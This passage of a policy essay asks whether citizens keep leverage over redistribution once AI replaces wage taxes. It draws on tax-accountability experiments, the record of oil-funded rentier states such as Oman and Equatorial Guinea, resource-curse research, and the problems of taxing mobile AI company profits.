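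The most serious evidence against the tax theory comes from Ghana and Uganda. In *Taxation without representation?* (2017), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues gave large representative samples in both countries a chance to sign petitions and donate money to support scrutiny of public spending. The researchers varied whether the money being spent came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. About half the participants signed and donated whatever the source. The result was the same among wealthier people, better-educated people and taxpayers. The later version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), offers two reasons why the source might not matter. Much of the tax is value-added tax (VAT), which buyers pay as part of the price and may not notice, and people in both countries feel strongly that all public money is theirs. In six separate experiments, de la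 Cuesta and Milner found no sign that people demanded more accountability for aid than for oil.

These results can be reconciled with the Congolese one, because in Kananga a collector stood at the door asking for money, whereas the Ghanaians and Ugandans only learned where some public money had come from. They fit less well with the idea that tax money is politically special. According to *Owning It*, a group of experiments in the same two countries, people demand more from government when they feel that public money belongs to them. Paying a tax may create that feeling, but people who already regard their country's oil as their own can have it without paying. Alvarado (2024) suggests that a sense of ownership could be built without taxation, and tests the idea in Peruvian villages. If so, people could come to feel the same way about revenue from AI.

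### Whether governments spend tax money differently

Citizens' demands affect redistribution only if governments respond to them. In 2017 Lucie Gadenne compared how Brazilian municipalities used two kinds of extra revenue. Some municipalities joined a programme to modernise their tax offices, which increased the local tax they collected. Some received larger federal grants, which rise in steps with population and can be spent as freely as local taxes. Municipalities spent part of the extra tax revenue on more and better school facilities, while the extra grants had no detectable effect on local infrastructure.

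This is stronger evidence for premise 2 than any of the experiments, because it concerns what officials did. But the cause is harder to isolate than in an experiment. Municipalities chose whether and when to join the programme, and a mayor who wants to build schools has more reason to join. Gadenne's comparison of early and late joiners reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Modernising a town hall may also make it better at getting schools built, apart from any effect of taxation.

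In 2004, Michael Ross tested whether taxation leads to representation, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Higher taxes relative to people's incomes did not make countries more democratic, but higher taxes relative to the government services people received did. This suggests that people press for a say in government when they think they are getting too little for their taxes. Someone who gets far more from the state than she pays has less reason to complain about this. A comparison of countries can't rule out every other cause, and the long dispute about oil and democracy centers on the same problem.

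The results from Kananga don't apply directly to Denmark or the United States. Employers in rich countries deduct income tax from most employees' wages, so those employees can't easily refuse to pay it, although a plumber who takes cash can. Weigel found larger effects in neighbourhoods that had seen less of the state, and Danes already have plenty of contact with theirs. The experiments also all tested adding a tax or mentioning one, whereas AI would gradually remove taxes from people whose families have paid them for generations, in countries that already have parties, courts and budget offices. No experiment has tested whether those institutions would keep working for a long time after the taxes that helped create them are gone.

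Rich countries provide some evidence against a strong version of the theory. The poorer of the two invented households at the start received 16,000 a year more in benefits and services than it paid in tax, so the government would save money if the family moved abroad. Governments support millions of families like this one. They may do so partly because the children will pay taxes later, but the parents' threat to stop paying can't explain the support.

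### Taxes that people don't notice

Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes once wages become too small to tax. Everyone who buys anything would then still be a taxpayer, but it is less clear whether they would act like one. People pay direct taxes to the government on their income or property, while sellers pay indirect taxes and recover the cost through their prices. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, by de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, reports that most tax revenue worldwide already comes from indirect taxes, and cites estimates that about 44% of Americans and 43% of Britons pay no income tax.

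They tested the difference with a game in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, in 72 sessions of 16 people. One player, the Citizen, earned a wage by doing a small task and bought something useful, such as soap or rice. Another player, the Leader, then received 1,000 shillings and decided how much to share with the Citizen. The Citizen could give up 100 shillings to fine the Leader 400 for sharing too little. Each pair played only once, so a purely selfish Citizen would never pay for a fine. The game therefore measures how much people want to punish a stingy leader when doing so can't get them a better deal next time.

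In one version the Leader's money was a windfall. In the others the Citizen paid a tax of 500, which the researchers doubled. Some Citizens handed over the tax in coins, while others paid it in the price of the soap and watched the researchers take it out and give it to the Leader. Both groups demanded more from the Leader than the windfall group did. For a third group, the researchers mentioned the tax during training and then just charged the higher price, which cut the effect in half. Only 30% of that group could later say where the Leader's money came from, compared with 69% of those who saw the tax taken out of the price.

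So the effect depended on people noticing the tax, and an indirect tax worked as well as a direct one if they did. De la Cuesta and colleagues expect people to notice a new consumption tax but to get used to the higher prices over time. African governments often faced protests when they introduced VAT. In the first year, people would almost certainly notice a consumption tax high enough to replace all other taxes, but its effect twenty years later is more doubtful.

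*Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* compares 194 countries and gives the theory only partial support. Between 1980 and 2018, growth in indirect taxes was associated with lower accountability, measured by an index of citizens' power over their government. Growth in direct taxes was associated with less corruption but no change in accountability. Direct taxes look better than indirect ones on both measures, but the comparison doesn't show that raising income taxes makes a government more accountable. Governments that fear their citizens may also prefer taxes that are hard to see, in which case weak accountability came before the growth in indirect taxes.

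European prices already include VAT, so shoppers take the full cost into account but may forget that the government gets some of it. Forgetting this weakens scrutiny of the government, though a line on the receipt might help people remember. American shops usually add sales tax at the till, so shoppers give too little attention to the cost itself, which matters less for scrutiny. When Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2008), in *Salience and Taxation*, put labels showing the full price on 750 products in a grocery store, sales of those products fell by 8%. In a laboratory experiment, Sausgruber and Tyran (2004), in *Testing the Mill Hypothesis of Fiscal Illusion*, also found that people underestimate the burden of indirect taxes.

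People don't change their behaviour to avoid a tax they haven't noticed, though. *Hidden Taxes*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, argues that such taxes might let governments raise and redistribute money with less damage to the economy. A hidden tax could therefore make a government more able to redistribute while making citizens less likely to check whether it does.

### When the state taxes its own payments

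Now suppose nobody earns a wage. The government gets its revenue from AI companies, pays every citizen 100 a month and takes 30 back as income tax. Everyone files a tax return, and official statistics show that citizens pay 30% of their income in tax.

The table shows what one person adds to or takes from the government's budget each month, leaving out public services.

| What the person does | Worker who earns 100 and owes 30 | Recipient who gets 100 and owes 30 |
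|---|---|---|
| Pays the tax | +30 | −70 |
| Refuses to pay, and the government does nothing | 0 | −100 |
| Refuses to pay, and the government deducts 30 from the payment | (no payment to cut) | −70 |
| Leaves the country | 0 | 0 |

The government loses 30 a month when a worker leaves, but saves 70 when someone living on state payments leaves. In Bates and Lien's model, a ruler makes concessions to keep the tax base from escaping. This government has no such reason to make concessions to recipients, because it saves money if they go. Refusing to pay tax would give recipients leverage for a month at most. Switching to a consumption tax wouldn't help them either, because a government that collects less from sales can reduce the payments to match. People with income from outside the state, such as from savings, land or shares in an AI company, could still withhold something, so any influence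 that comes from paying taxes would belong to people with capital.

A law or constitution might forbid the government to cut the payment, but then the law protects the recipient and the tax contributes nothing.

Levi's argument about the cost of collection also fails when citizens' income comes from the government, because the government can deduct the tax before paying them, without needing inspectors or goodwill. Today's payroll deductions are easier to evade, since a worker and an employer can agree on payment in cash, while a recipient of government payments could make such an agreement only with the government itself.

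Some of the psychological effect could survive. If people think of the full 100 as theirs, a deduction of 30 may feel like a loss, though the Citizens in Kampala had worked for the money they were taxed on. Paler's participants paid from an endowment and cared more about the budget mainly because they believed taxes helped fund it. In the imagined state that belief would be mistaken, because the 30 is the government's own money coming back. People might still watch the budget closely if they regarded the AI revenue itself as theirs, as Ghanaians and Ugandans seem to regard oil and aid. But the government could avoid a visible tax by paying everyone a flat 70, which would cost the same. Citizens who did resent a tax would have to act through elections or protest, since refusing to pay would no longer reduce the government's revenue.

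Many pensioners already have little leverage as taxpayers. Britain, Germany and the United States all tax public pensions to some extent, but if a pensioner with no other income refused to pay, the government could reduce the pension. The tax governments collect on these pensions is unlikely to explain why they are generous. Pensioners vote in large numbers and can point to the taxes and contributions they paid when they worked. They also live among workers who fund the state and expect to retire. In a society where no one had ever had a job, people could still vote, but they would have no past contributions to point to and no workers around them funding the system from their wages.

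## What oil-funded states show about spending on citizens

Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil rather than from their citizens' earnings. An oil-exporting state needs engineers, a port and pipeline guards, but it can fund itself without taxing wages. How such states treat their people is the closest historical test of the argument that redistribution could weaken if AI makes governments less dependent on people's work and taxes.

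### The theory of the rentier state

A rentier state gets most of its income from rents, usually from abroad, rather than from taxing its population. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy wrote mostly about what oil money did to Iran's economy, but he ended by remarking that a government with this kind of income can grow without taxing its citizens, so it doesn't depend on them, and that it has money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani built on this in a 1987 book they edited, which treats handing out money, rather than collecting it, as the main job of an oil state. Writers in this tradition reversed the American Revolution's slogan to "no representation without taxation".

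Iran's government did not depend on taxpayers, but a revolution still overthrew it nine years after Mahdavy's essay. The sociologist Theda Skocpol attributed the Shah's fall partly to his oil income, which had let him rule without allying with any independent social class.

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, describe two opposite predictions about how a ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes will spend oil money. Rentier state theorists expect him to buy loyalty by giving the whole population schools, health care and other benefits. Scholars who build formal models of oil states expect him to neglect the population and share the money among a small elite. In these models, the ruler gains little from a healthy and educated workforce because he doesn't depend on its taxes. He may also want to keep people uneducated, since educated people can organise against him more easily.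 The argument about AI mostly concerns the lost return on schools, but a ruler who fears educated citizens has a further reason to close them.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Both predictions have come true somewhere. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and each then spent decades under one autocrat, Sultan Qaboos in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog compare the two countries' income from natural resources and their child deaths per 1,000 births.

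| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rents per head, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 | just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Average for the region | 32 (Middle East) | 89 (sub-Saharan Africa) |

Mortality fell by 94% in Oman and 59% in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog label the Omani figures child mortality and the Guinean ones infant mortality, which normally covers only the first year of life. If the measures differ, the true gap is wider than the table shows.

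The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, whose oil boom began only in the mid-1990s. Oman had been exporting oil since the 1960s, so it had much longer to build hospitals. But in 2010, after about 15 years of large oil revenues, Equatorial Guinea's state barely existed outside the security services, and its children were still more likely to die than those in the average African country, which had far less money.

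Not every oil state looks like this, though people who write about AI sometimes assume so. In *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is almost certainly wrong for Oman, because a country where most people lived in abject poverty would not have a child mortality rate of 9 per 1,000, less than a third of the regional average. The description doesn't fit Saudi Arabia well either, since Eibl and Hertog consider the Gulf monarchies quite successful at providing basic public services. Child mortality and public services aren't direct measures of poverty, however, and many Saudis may be poor. The description fits Venezuela better after its economic collapse in the 2010s, but for decades before that the country paid for generous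 welfare out of oil revenue.

Irwin and colleagues use oil-funded states to argue that governments stop looking after people they don't need. Oman is evidence against a simple version of that claim, because its government built schools and clinics for Omanis even though it needed hardly any taxes from them.

### Why Oman started spending

Oman at first spent little on its citizens. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, refused to share the new oil money and stalled the few health and education projects he had started. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools would breed rebels and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

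Sultan Said bin Taimur of Oman faced a rebellion even though he had not educated his people. An insurgency began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and in 1968 its leaders became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country. The rebels complained mainly that Oman remained undeveloped while oil revenue grew and people in neighbouring Gulf states lived better every year. Another group then organised discontented young people in the north. When it attacked the army there in 1970, British officials and the sultan's son, Qaboos, feared that the government would fall, and Qaboos deposed his father with British support.

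Within days Qaboos ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies. Total spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose by another 70% in 1972. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. According to British records of private conversations, he regarded rapid development as important to the country's stability.

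He also kept paying for soldiers. In 1975 the government spent more than 500 million rials, 45% of it on defence and security. The remaining 275 million or so, for everything else, was over three times the entire budget of 1973. A government without oil would have had to choose between the army and the schools, or raise taxes. By 1976 the army had defeated the rebels in Dhofar, and many of their supporters had gone over to the Sultan.

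Eibl and Hertog developed a general theory from this case. They think oil rulers under no pressure will usually enrich a small circle, as the formal models predict, but will turn to welfare when an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government. A brief riot won't push them to do this, because they can wait for it to end. A separatist movement won't either, because better clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own state.

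Oman was an unusual case because British advisers worked in the palace and the ruler's son wanted the throne, so Eibl and Hertog tested the theory on countries around the world since 1950. They compared each country where a movement posed a substantial threat to the government with a combination of countries that faced no such threat and together matched its earlier development. In oil-rich countries, a threat to the central government raised secondary school enrolment by 15 percentage points over the following 15 years, and access to health care and education became more equal. They found no consistent improvement after separatist revolts, or after any kind of revolt in countries without oil.

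Eibl and Hertog's result holds for left-wing movements but not for religious and fascist ones, though the data include few of those. Threats also don't arise at random, and Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that poor services might cause revolts. They argue that this would make improvement harder to detect, because the threatened countries would start on a worse path. They lacked good data on government spending, so they measured outcomes such as enrolment instead.

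Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it. They find that direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively.

If Eibl and Hertog are right, some governments that need neither people's taxes nor much of their work still provide welfare because they fear revolt. This supports the claim in premise 2 that rulers respond to leverage. It also means that redistribution can continue after people lose their leverage as taxpayers and workers, as long as they can still threaten the government in some other way.

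### Whether oil makes governments less generous

Eibl and Hertog compared threatened oil states with unthreatened ones. They did not test whether unthreatened oil states provide less welfare than countries without oil, which is the question that matters most for the argument about AI.

Most of the statistical studies that Eibl and Hertog review find that countries with more natural resources do worse on health and education than other countries with the same income per head. Eibl and Hertog think this comparison is misleading. A hypothetical country might produce $10,000 per person without oil and $30,000 with it. Its schools may be worse than those of a country that reached $30,000 through industry, but still much better than they would have been without oil. The few studies that try to avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education.

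The comparison with the industrial country is more relevant to AI, though. A rich democracy that automates its economy already has schools and pensions, and the question is whether its citizens will keep them. Hardly any oil state has been in this position, because most had no large tax-funded welfare state when the oil money arrived. The finding that oil improved health in poor countries is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to pensions in France.

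Oman is evidence that benefits may outlast the reason for introducing them. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government has kept providing generous services. Cutting a benefit gives its recipients a reason to unite against the government, so even a ruler who no longer faces rebels has some reason to keep it. However, Omanis could still rebel, so their case doesn't show whether benefits would last if people lost that ability.

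Gulf governments have more recently tried to reform their budgets. For *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021), researchers asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and types of public spending, and the answers produced a clear ranking. A government could use such a ranking to protect what people value most, but also to identify which benefits it could cut with the least trouble.

### Oil money and democracy

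A ruler who grants welfare can also withdraw it, so people in oil states would be more secure if they could vote him out. Political scientists have debated for more than two decades whether oil prevents people from gaining that power.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes from a large body of research that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully became democratic. An analysis pooling 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy. Ross considers the evidence much less clear for existing democracies. Some studies find that oil stabilises them, and others find no such effect.

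A correlation between oil and autocracy might have other causes, such as a country's history or its neighbours. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that simple comparisons between countries imply that, without oil, Venezuela would have developed like Denmark. They prefer to compare it with Colombia, which was also poor, racially stratified and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. They tracked the share of each government's revenue that came from oil or minerals over time and found no effect on democracy in either direction. Their 2011 version, with data going back to 1800, reached the same conclusion.

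Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the 2011 data and found a recent change that was hard to see over the long period studied. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person in a year, so more than half the period provides almost no information about oil's effect. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant production became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and about five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 per person count as oil producers.

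Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies controlled the industry and kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalised the oil fields or forced the companies to accept worse terms, just as prices soared. This explanation fits the timing, but many other things changed around then too. Communist rule in eastern Europe collapsed in the decade after 1980, including in countries with little oil, such as Poland and Hungary.

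If the explanation is right, oil did little to keep autocrats in power while private companies took the profits, but helped keep them there once the state did. That would complicate plans to tax AI heavily and share out the proceeds. Governments must collect AI profits to redistribute them, but collecting them may also make it easier to rule without consent.

In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall noticed that most researchers drop a country from the analysis for any year with a missing figure. Dictatorships publish fewer figures, so the remaining sample contains too many democracies. Lall instead filled each gap with several estimates based on the rest of the data and reanalysed seven studies. The studies had originally conflicted, but the new results mostly agreed with Andersen and Ross's finding that the curse appears only after the nationalisations. The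 method's accuracy depends on how well the available data predict the figures governments left out.

Lall also found that since 1980, oil revenue has prolonged dictatorships but destabilised democracies, which is one of the more worrying findings for rich countries. Smith and Waldner reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the political resource curse is overwhelmingly a feature of the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped new democracies elsewhere survive in recent decades. Indonesia and Latin American oil producers became democratic.

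Smith and Waldner think the small Gulf states distort the statistics through survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Without oil, a tiny sheikhdom might have become part of a larger neighbour and would not appear in the data as a country. The sheikhdoms that survived are both rich in oil and autocratic. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they no longer find a resource curse.

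The Gulf monarchies are the best evidence that oil money keeps people from gaining political power, and also among the best examples of oil money paying for welfare. Their citizens have received schools and hospitals for half a century with little say in how they are governed. This suggests that redistribution can continue for a long time without democracy. But rulers choose who receives it, and migrant workers, who do much of the work in the Gulf, get far less than citizens.

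### Institutions that came before the oil

The average effect of oil on democracy matters less for the AI debate than its effect on countries that already had working elections and courts. In *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, Cabrales and Hauk model entirely selfish politicians who would like to keep all the oil money, and voters who can elect someone else or start a revolution.

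In this model, institutions affect how much of the oil money a government must offer voters to stay in office. As a simplified example, suppose the oil is worth 100 to the governing party, which knows how to manage it. If civil servants keep their jobs after an election and the records are open, a new party could get 95 out of it. Opposition parties competing for votes would offer voters all 95, so the government must offer about the same and keeps only about 5. If every official leaves with the old minister, a new party might get just 40, so the government can win by offering 40 and keep 60.

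In Cabrales and Hauk's model, education makes opposition parties better at managing the oil, and ordinary people too if they take over in a revolution. A government that fears revolution therefore has a reason to limit schooling, especially when there is more oil to seize. Cabrales and Hauk find that oil increases education where institutions are good and reduces it where they are bad. They present some evidence for this from comparisons between countries, which they call preliminary.

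Sultan Said behaved as the model predicts, but his son Qaboos did the opposite when facing the same rebels. People who get a school from the government may become less willing to overthrow it. Qaboos was counting on this effect, which the model leaves out. Eibl and Hertog's results suggest that oil rulers have more often chosen as Qaboos did than as Said did, at least when the threat came from the left.

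Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries before and after the peak of their oil discoveries, when the rate of new finds starts to decline. They expected rulers to tighten their control over the remaining oil unless democratic institutions stopped them. They compared each country with a weighted average of similar countries without such a peak. After the peak, the oil countries were on average 8% less democratic than their comparison averages. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change.

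This is weak reassurance for established democracies, because neither India nor Colombia depends on oil revenue. Haber and Menaldo use Colombia as their example of a country without much oil, and report that oil supplied less than 1% of its government's revenue between 1977 and 2003. We can't learn much from the survival of Colombian democracy about a government that gets most of its money from a new source. Norway is a better example because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, but it is only one country.

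### How AI differs from oil

Other minerals don't seem to have the same political effects as oil. Ross reports that petroleum is the only resource that researchers have consistently linked to less democracy. Eibl and Hertog's result also disappears when they replace oil revenue with income from other minerals or with foreign aid, though these sources bring in much less money. If oil's effects don't extend to other minerals, they may not extend to AI, which differs from oil in several ways that clearly matter for redistribution.

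Oil makes a government rich without taking away most people's work. An oil boom can hurt other exporters by pushing up the exchange rate, but a farmer the state ignores can go on farming. Transformative AI would remove most wages while enriching the state, so the same neglect would do far more harm. People would also lose the leverage that workers in oil states still have through strikes. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 cut off much of the Shah's revenue and helped bring him down. In a democracy, the loss of wages could help in one way, because most voters, rather than a minority, would then want generous payments. In countries without free elections, the loss of both wages and leverage makes the outlook much worse.

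Oil also runs out, so a ruler who plans ahead has some reason to educate people who can earn a living and pay taxes once it is gone. AI chips wear out, but a government can replace them, so it would never need to prepare for a return to human labour. This makes the outlook for schools and training worse than in oil states. The effect may be small, since Equatorial Guinea's government has invested little in its people even though its oil will run out. Pensions and cash payments would benefit from a lasting source of income. Oil states often make promises when prices are high and have to break them when prices fall. AI revenue might be steadier, though competition between AI companies could make it just as unpredictable.

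The most hopeful difference between AI and oil is that AI is arriving in established democracies. Most of the leading AI companies are American, though China has several, and many of the countries likely to adopt AI early have had elections, independent courts and large welfare states for generations. Most oil states had none of these when the money came. The strongest evidence for a resource curse is about dictatorships surviving, so it would be a mistake to apply it directly to Germany or Canada. But the evidence that institutions protect a country comes mostly from places where people still did the government's work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI could also take over drafting and enforcing laws, the institutions would change along with the revenue.

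The worst difference may be that AI could replace soldiers and officials, whom every oil state still needs. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers turn to welfare partly because repression is risky when soldiers may change sides. A ruler with automated weapons and surveillance would have less to fear from a movement like the one in Oman, and so less reason to build clinics. He would be more like the oil rulers who face no threat, and Eibl and Hertog think those rulers usually keep the money. Automated officials could do some good. The Gulf monarchies are better at handing out benefits than at regulating or gathering information, and AI could help a weak state get services to people. But the state would gain this capacity to redistribute as autocrats lost one of their main reasons to use it.

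Oil states have also existed alongside other kinds of state. Omani rebels could point to better living standards across the border, and British officials pressed the Sultan to build hospitals. If AI reduced the need for people in most countries at about the same time, there might be fewer generous neighbours to compare with and fewer foreign governments interested in objecting. That possibility makes the outlook somewhat worse, though people could still make the comparison if a few countries kept sharing the gains.

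Finally, governments have a harder time collecting money from AI than from oil. Oil fields can't be moved, and most exporting governments have controlled theirs since the 1970s, whereas private companies own most advanced AI and can move their profits abroad.

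## When governments depend on AI companies for revenue

A government that replaces lost wage taxes with taxes on AI profits may solve its revenue problem, but it then depends on payments from a few companies. In Bates and Lien's model, taxpayers gain influence when they can deprive the government of revenue. If the model is right, taxing AI heavily would shift influence from wage-earners to AI companies.

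If 30 million workers pay nearly all of a country's taxes, the government loses almost nothing in taxes when one emigrates, and the workers can't easily agree to act together. If three AI companies each pay a sixth of all taxes, the government loses a sixth of its tax revenue when one leaves, and that company's chief executive can make the threat alone. But three companies are much easier to audit than 30 million people, and the threat works only if the company could actually leave.

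Ireland gets much of its corporate tax from a handful of American multinationals. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government spent years fighting the order in court, and lost in 2024. Apple also employed thousands of people in Ireland, so tax wasn't the only thing at stake. Ireland has kept its pensions, schools and hospitals throughout. A government can defer to a few companies about their taxes and still spend the tax they do pay on its citizens.

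### Why governments court investors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1982 that companies often get their way without threatening anyone. According to Farrelly's summary in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), a government can't compel people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. If it doubled the minimum wage overnight, unemployment would rise and capital would leave. Politicians foresee this and drop the idea before anyone has to lobby against it.

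An AI company that left a country would cause little direct unemployment, because data centres employ few people. It would instead hurt the government by reducing its revenue, and by disrupting its offices if they ran on the company's models. In that case, the company would have the kind of leverage that civil servants have when they strike.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined the theory with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and concluded that it is wrong in one sense and may be right in another. Once suitable taxes and transfers are in place, workers and owners can share consumption in almost any proportion and the owners will still keep investing. To achieve this, the government taxes the profits that owners take out for themselves and exempts what they reinvest.

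In the table below, an owner has a profit of 100. She can take it out now, or reinvest it at 5% and take out 105 next year.

| | Tax stays at 20% | Tax stays at 80% | Tax is 20% now, and she expects 50% next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps, if she takes it out now | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| She keeps, if she waits a year | 84 | 21 | 52.50 |
| Gain from waiting | 5% | 5% | −34% |

A steady tax of 80% leaves an investor much poorer than a steady tax of 20%, but it doesn't change her incentive to invest. An expected increase does, because she can avoid it by taking her money out before it takes effect. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore think the state may still depend on capital in one way, which is that investment falls while owners expect a tax increase. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) found that the same holds when capital can cross borders, so mobility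 makes capital income harder to tax only if investors expect taxes to rise.

A government would struggle to meet that condition during a transition to AI. As wages shrink relative to the economy, it has to raise taxes on capital repeatedly to keep revenue steady, and investors can foresee this years ahead. It could promise to stop at some rate, but a later parliament could break the promise. *Vanishing Tax on Capital Income in the Open Economy* treats the return on existing capital as pure rent, which a government can tax efficiently, whereas taxing new investment slows growth. Every government is therefore tempted to tax existing data centres, and a company planning a new one knows that its data centre will face the same risk once it is built.

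The tax also raises little if owners reinvest nearly everything, as they do in the second stage of Korinek and Lockwood's model, or if the tax office can't find the profits.

### What can leave and what has to stay

Profits are the easiest thing for a company to move abroad. An American AI company might sell services worth 100 million a year through a British subsidiary, at a cost of 60 million. With corporate tax at 25%, the subsidiary would owe 10 million on its profit of 40 million. If it pays a sister company abroad 38 million for the right to use the model, its British profit falls to 2 million and its tax to half a million, though the business itself hasn't changed. Tax officials can challenge a fee that no independent company would pay, but nobody sells anything quite like a leading AI model, so the right fee is hard to prove.

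A withholding tax would take a share of the fee as it leaves the country. At 5%, it would collect 1.9 million, though tax treaties often cap the rate. A 2% tax on the company's British sales would collect 2 million no matter how the company arranged its accounts.

A company can move its models and the legal rights to them almost as easily as its profits, by assigning them to another subsidiary, but land, power lines and finished data centres have to stay. Governments can tax that property or the electricity it uses. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They warn that such taxes may lead companies to look for lower rates elsewhere, including abroad, which would mostly affect where new data centres are built. Data centres may also earn little profit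 to tax, because many suppliers rent out similar chips, while few companies can offer a comparable model.

Customers mostly stay too, so a tax on what they buy is hard to avoid. But it also falls on companies that are losing money, and companies may pass it on in their prices. Customers who lose their wages also buy less, and the government gains nothing by taxing what they buy with money it gave them.

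### A simulated country that imports its AI

Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, built a simulation to test which of these taxes would reach the profits from AI. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), 2,000 households deal with companies, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods, and every payment is recorded as received by someone. Robots take over most routine work and AI takes over nearly all cognitive work, on a timetable fixed in advance. The AI's owner keeps a quarter of the value added in cognitive work as rent, which comes to about 13% of national output. In the main version, the owner is foreign and collects the rent as a licence fee that companies deduct from their taxable profits. Wossnig has Britain in mind as the country importing the AI.

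| Taxes in the importing country | Revenue from taxes on capital, robots and AI (share of output) | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No special taxes | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI revenue tax together | 5.2% | 48% |

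Ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing, because the fee is deductible and competition eliminates the other profits. The robot tax is easy to collect but misses the rent. The tax on AI revenue raises the same amount wherever the servers are, but the accounting trick in the British example reduces what it collects. Under a heavier set of taxes, making it easier for the owner to book the rent elsewhere cut revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

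In Wossnig's basic model, if nobody taxes the rent, the foreign owner spends it on shares in the importing country until it holds about 70% of that country's capital. This is the most alarming result but one of the least certain, because the model has no trade in goods and the owner can't buy anything else. When Wossnig let the owner take all the rent home as goods, the owner ended up with none of the country's capital, but output was 25 to 30% lower because less money stayed in the country to be invested. He thinks the real outcome would fall somewhere between the two.

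When the owner lives in the same country, the rent stays there and makes wealth more unequal. The richest tenth hold about 47% of household wealth, compared with 44% when the owner is foreign. A wealth tax can reach a resident owner, and a 5% rate brings inequality back to about the level with a foreign owner. For the United States, then, finding the money is less of a problem than getting the government to tax powerful residents.

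If the owner responds to a tax on the rent by deploying less AI, output falls to about 78% of the untaxed level, although revenue as a share of output hardly changes. Competition could remove the rent. If free models that anyone can run became as good as the leading commercial ones, prices would fall and the foreign owner would stop accumulating capital. The government would have no dominant company to fear, but it would lose the unusually high profits it had hoped to tax.

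Wossnig assumes that the rent will exist and last, though the leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote. His ranking of the taxes held when he varied the size of the rent, so it is more reliable than the percentages. The government in his simulation simply announces a tax and collects it, though he acknowledges that politics is the real constraint, because the owner can lobby or threaten to withdraw, and its home government can retaliate.

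### Countries without large AI companies

Most countries are in the position of Wossnig's Britain. They could lose wage taxes while the profits that replace those wages are recorded in another country. Many also have far less bargaining power, which depends heavily on the size of their market. An AI company would give up a lot of revenue by leaving the European Union but little by leaving a small, poor country, whose government would therefore struggle to impose a tax the company disliked.

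In 2021 more than 130 countries tried to limit competition over corporate tax rates by agreeing that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they book them. If a subsidiary pays only 5%, the parent company's home country can collect the other 10%, and if it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. Britain and most EU members began applying the rules in 2024. The United States did not adopt them, and argued that its own minimum taxes already covered its companies. In January 2026 more than 140 countries accepted an arrangement that exempts groups with an American parent from both of these top-up rules. A country can still raise its own tax to 15% on the profits that American companies book there.

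Even without the exemption, the minimum tax would do little for a country that only buys AI. In the British example, the 38 million would be taxed at 15% or more somewhere, but Britain wouldn't receive the money. A companion plan would have let the countries where customers live tax part of the largest multinationals' profits, but governments never put it into force.

Some countries have therefore introduced digital services taxes, charged on sales instead of profits. Britain's is 2% and covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so many AI subscriptions may fall outside it. The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against its companies. As Wossnig recounts, it investigated several of the taxes between 2019 and 2021 and prepared 25% tariffs, which it then suspended. A presidential memorandum in early 2025 called for new investigations. Canada has since repealed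 its tax, India has dropped a similar levy and Italy has agreed to reform its own. France has pushed for a higher rate despite American warnings.

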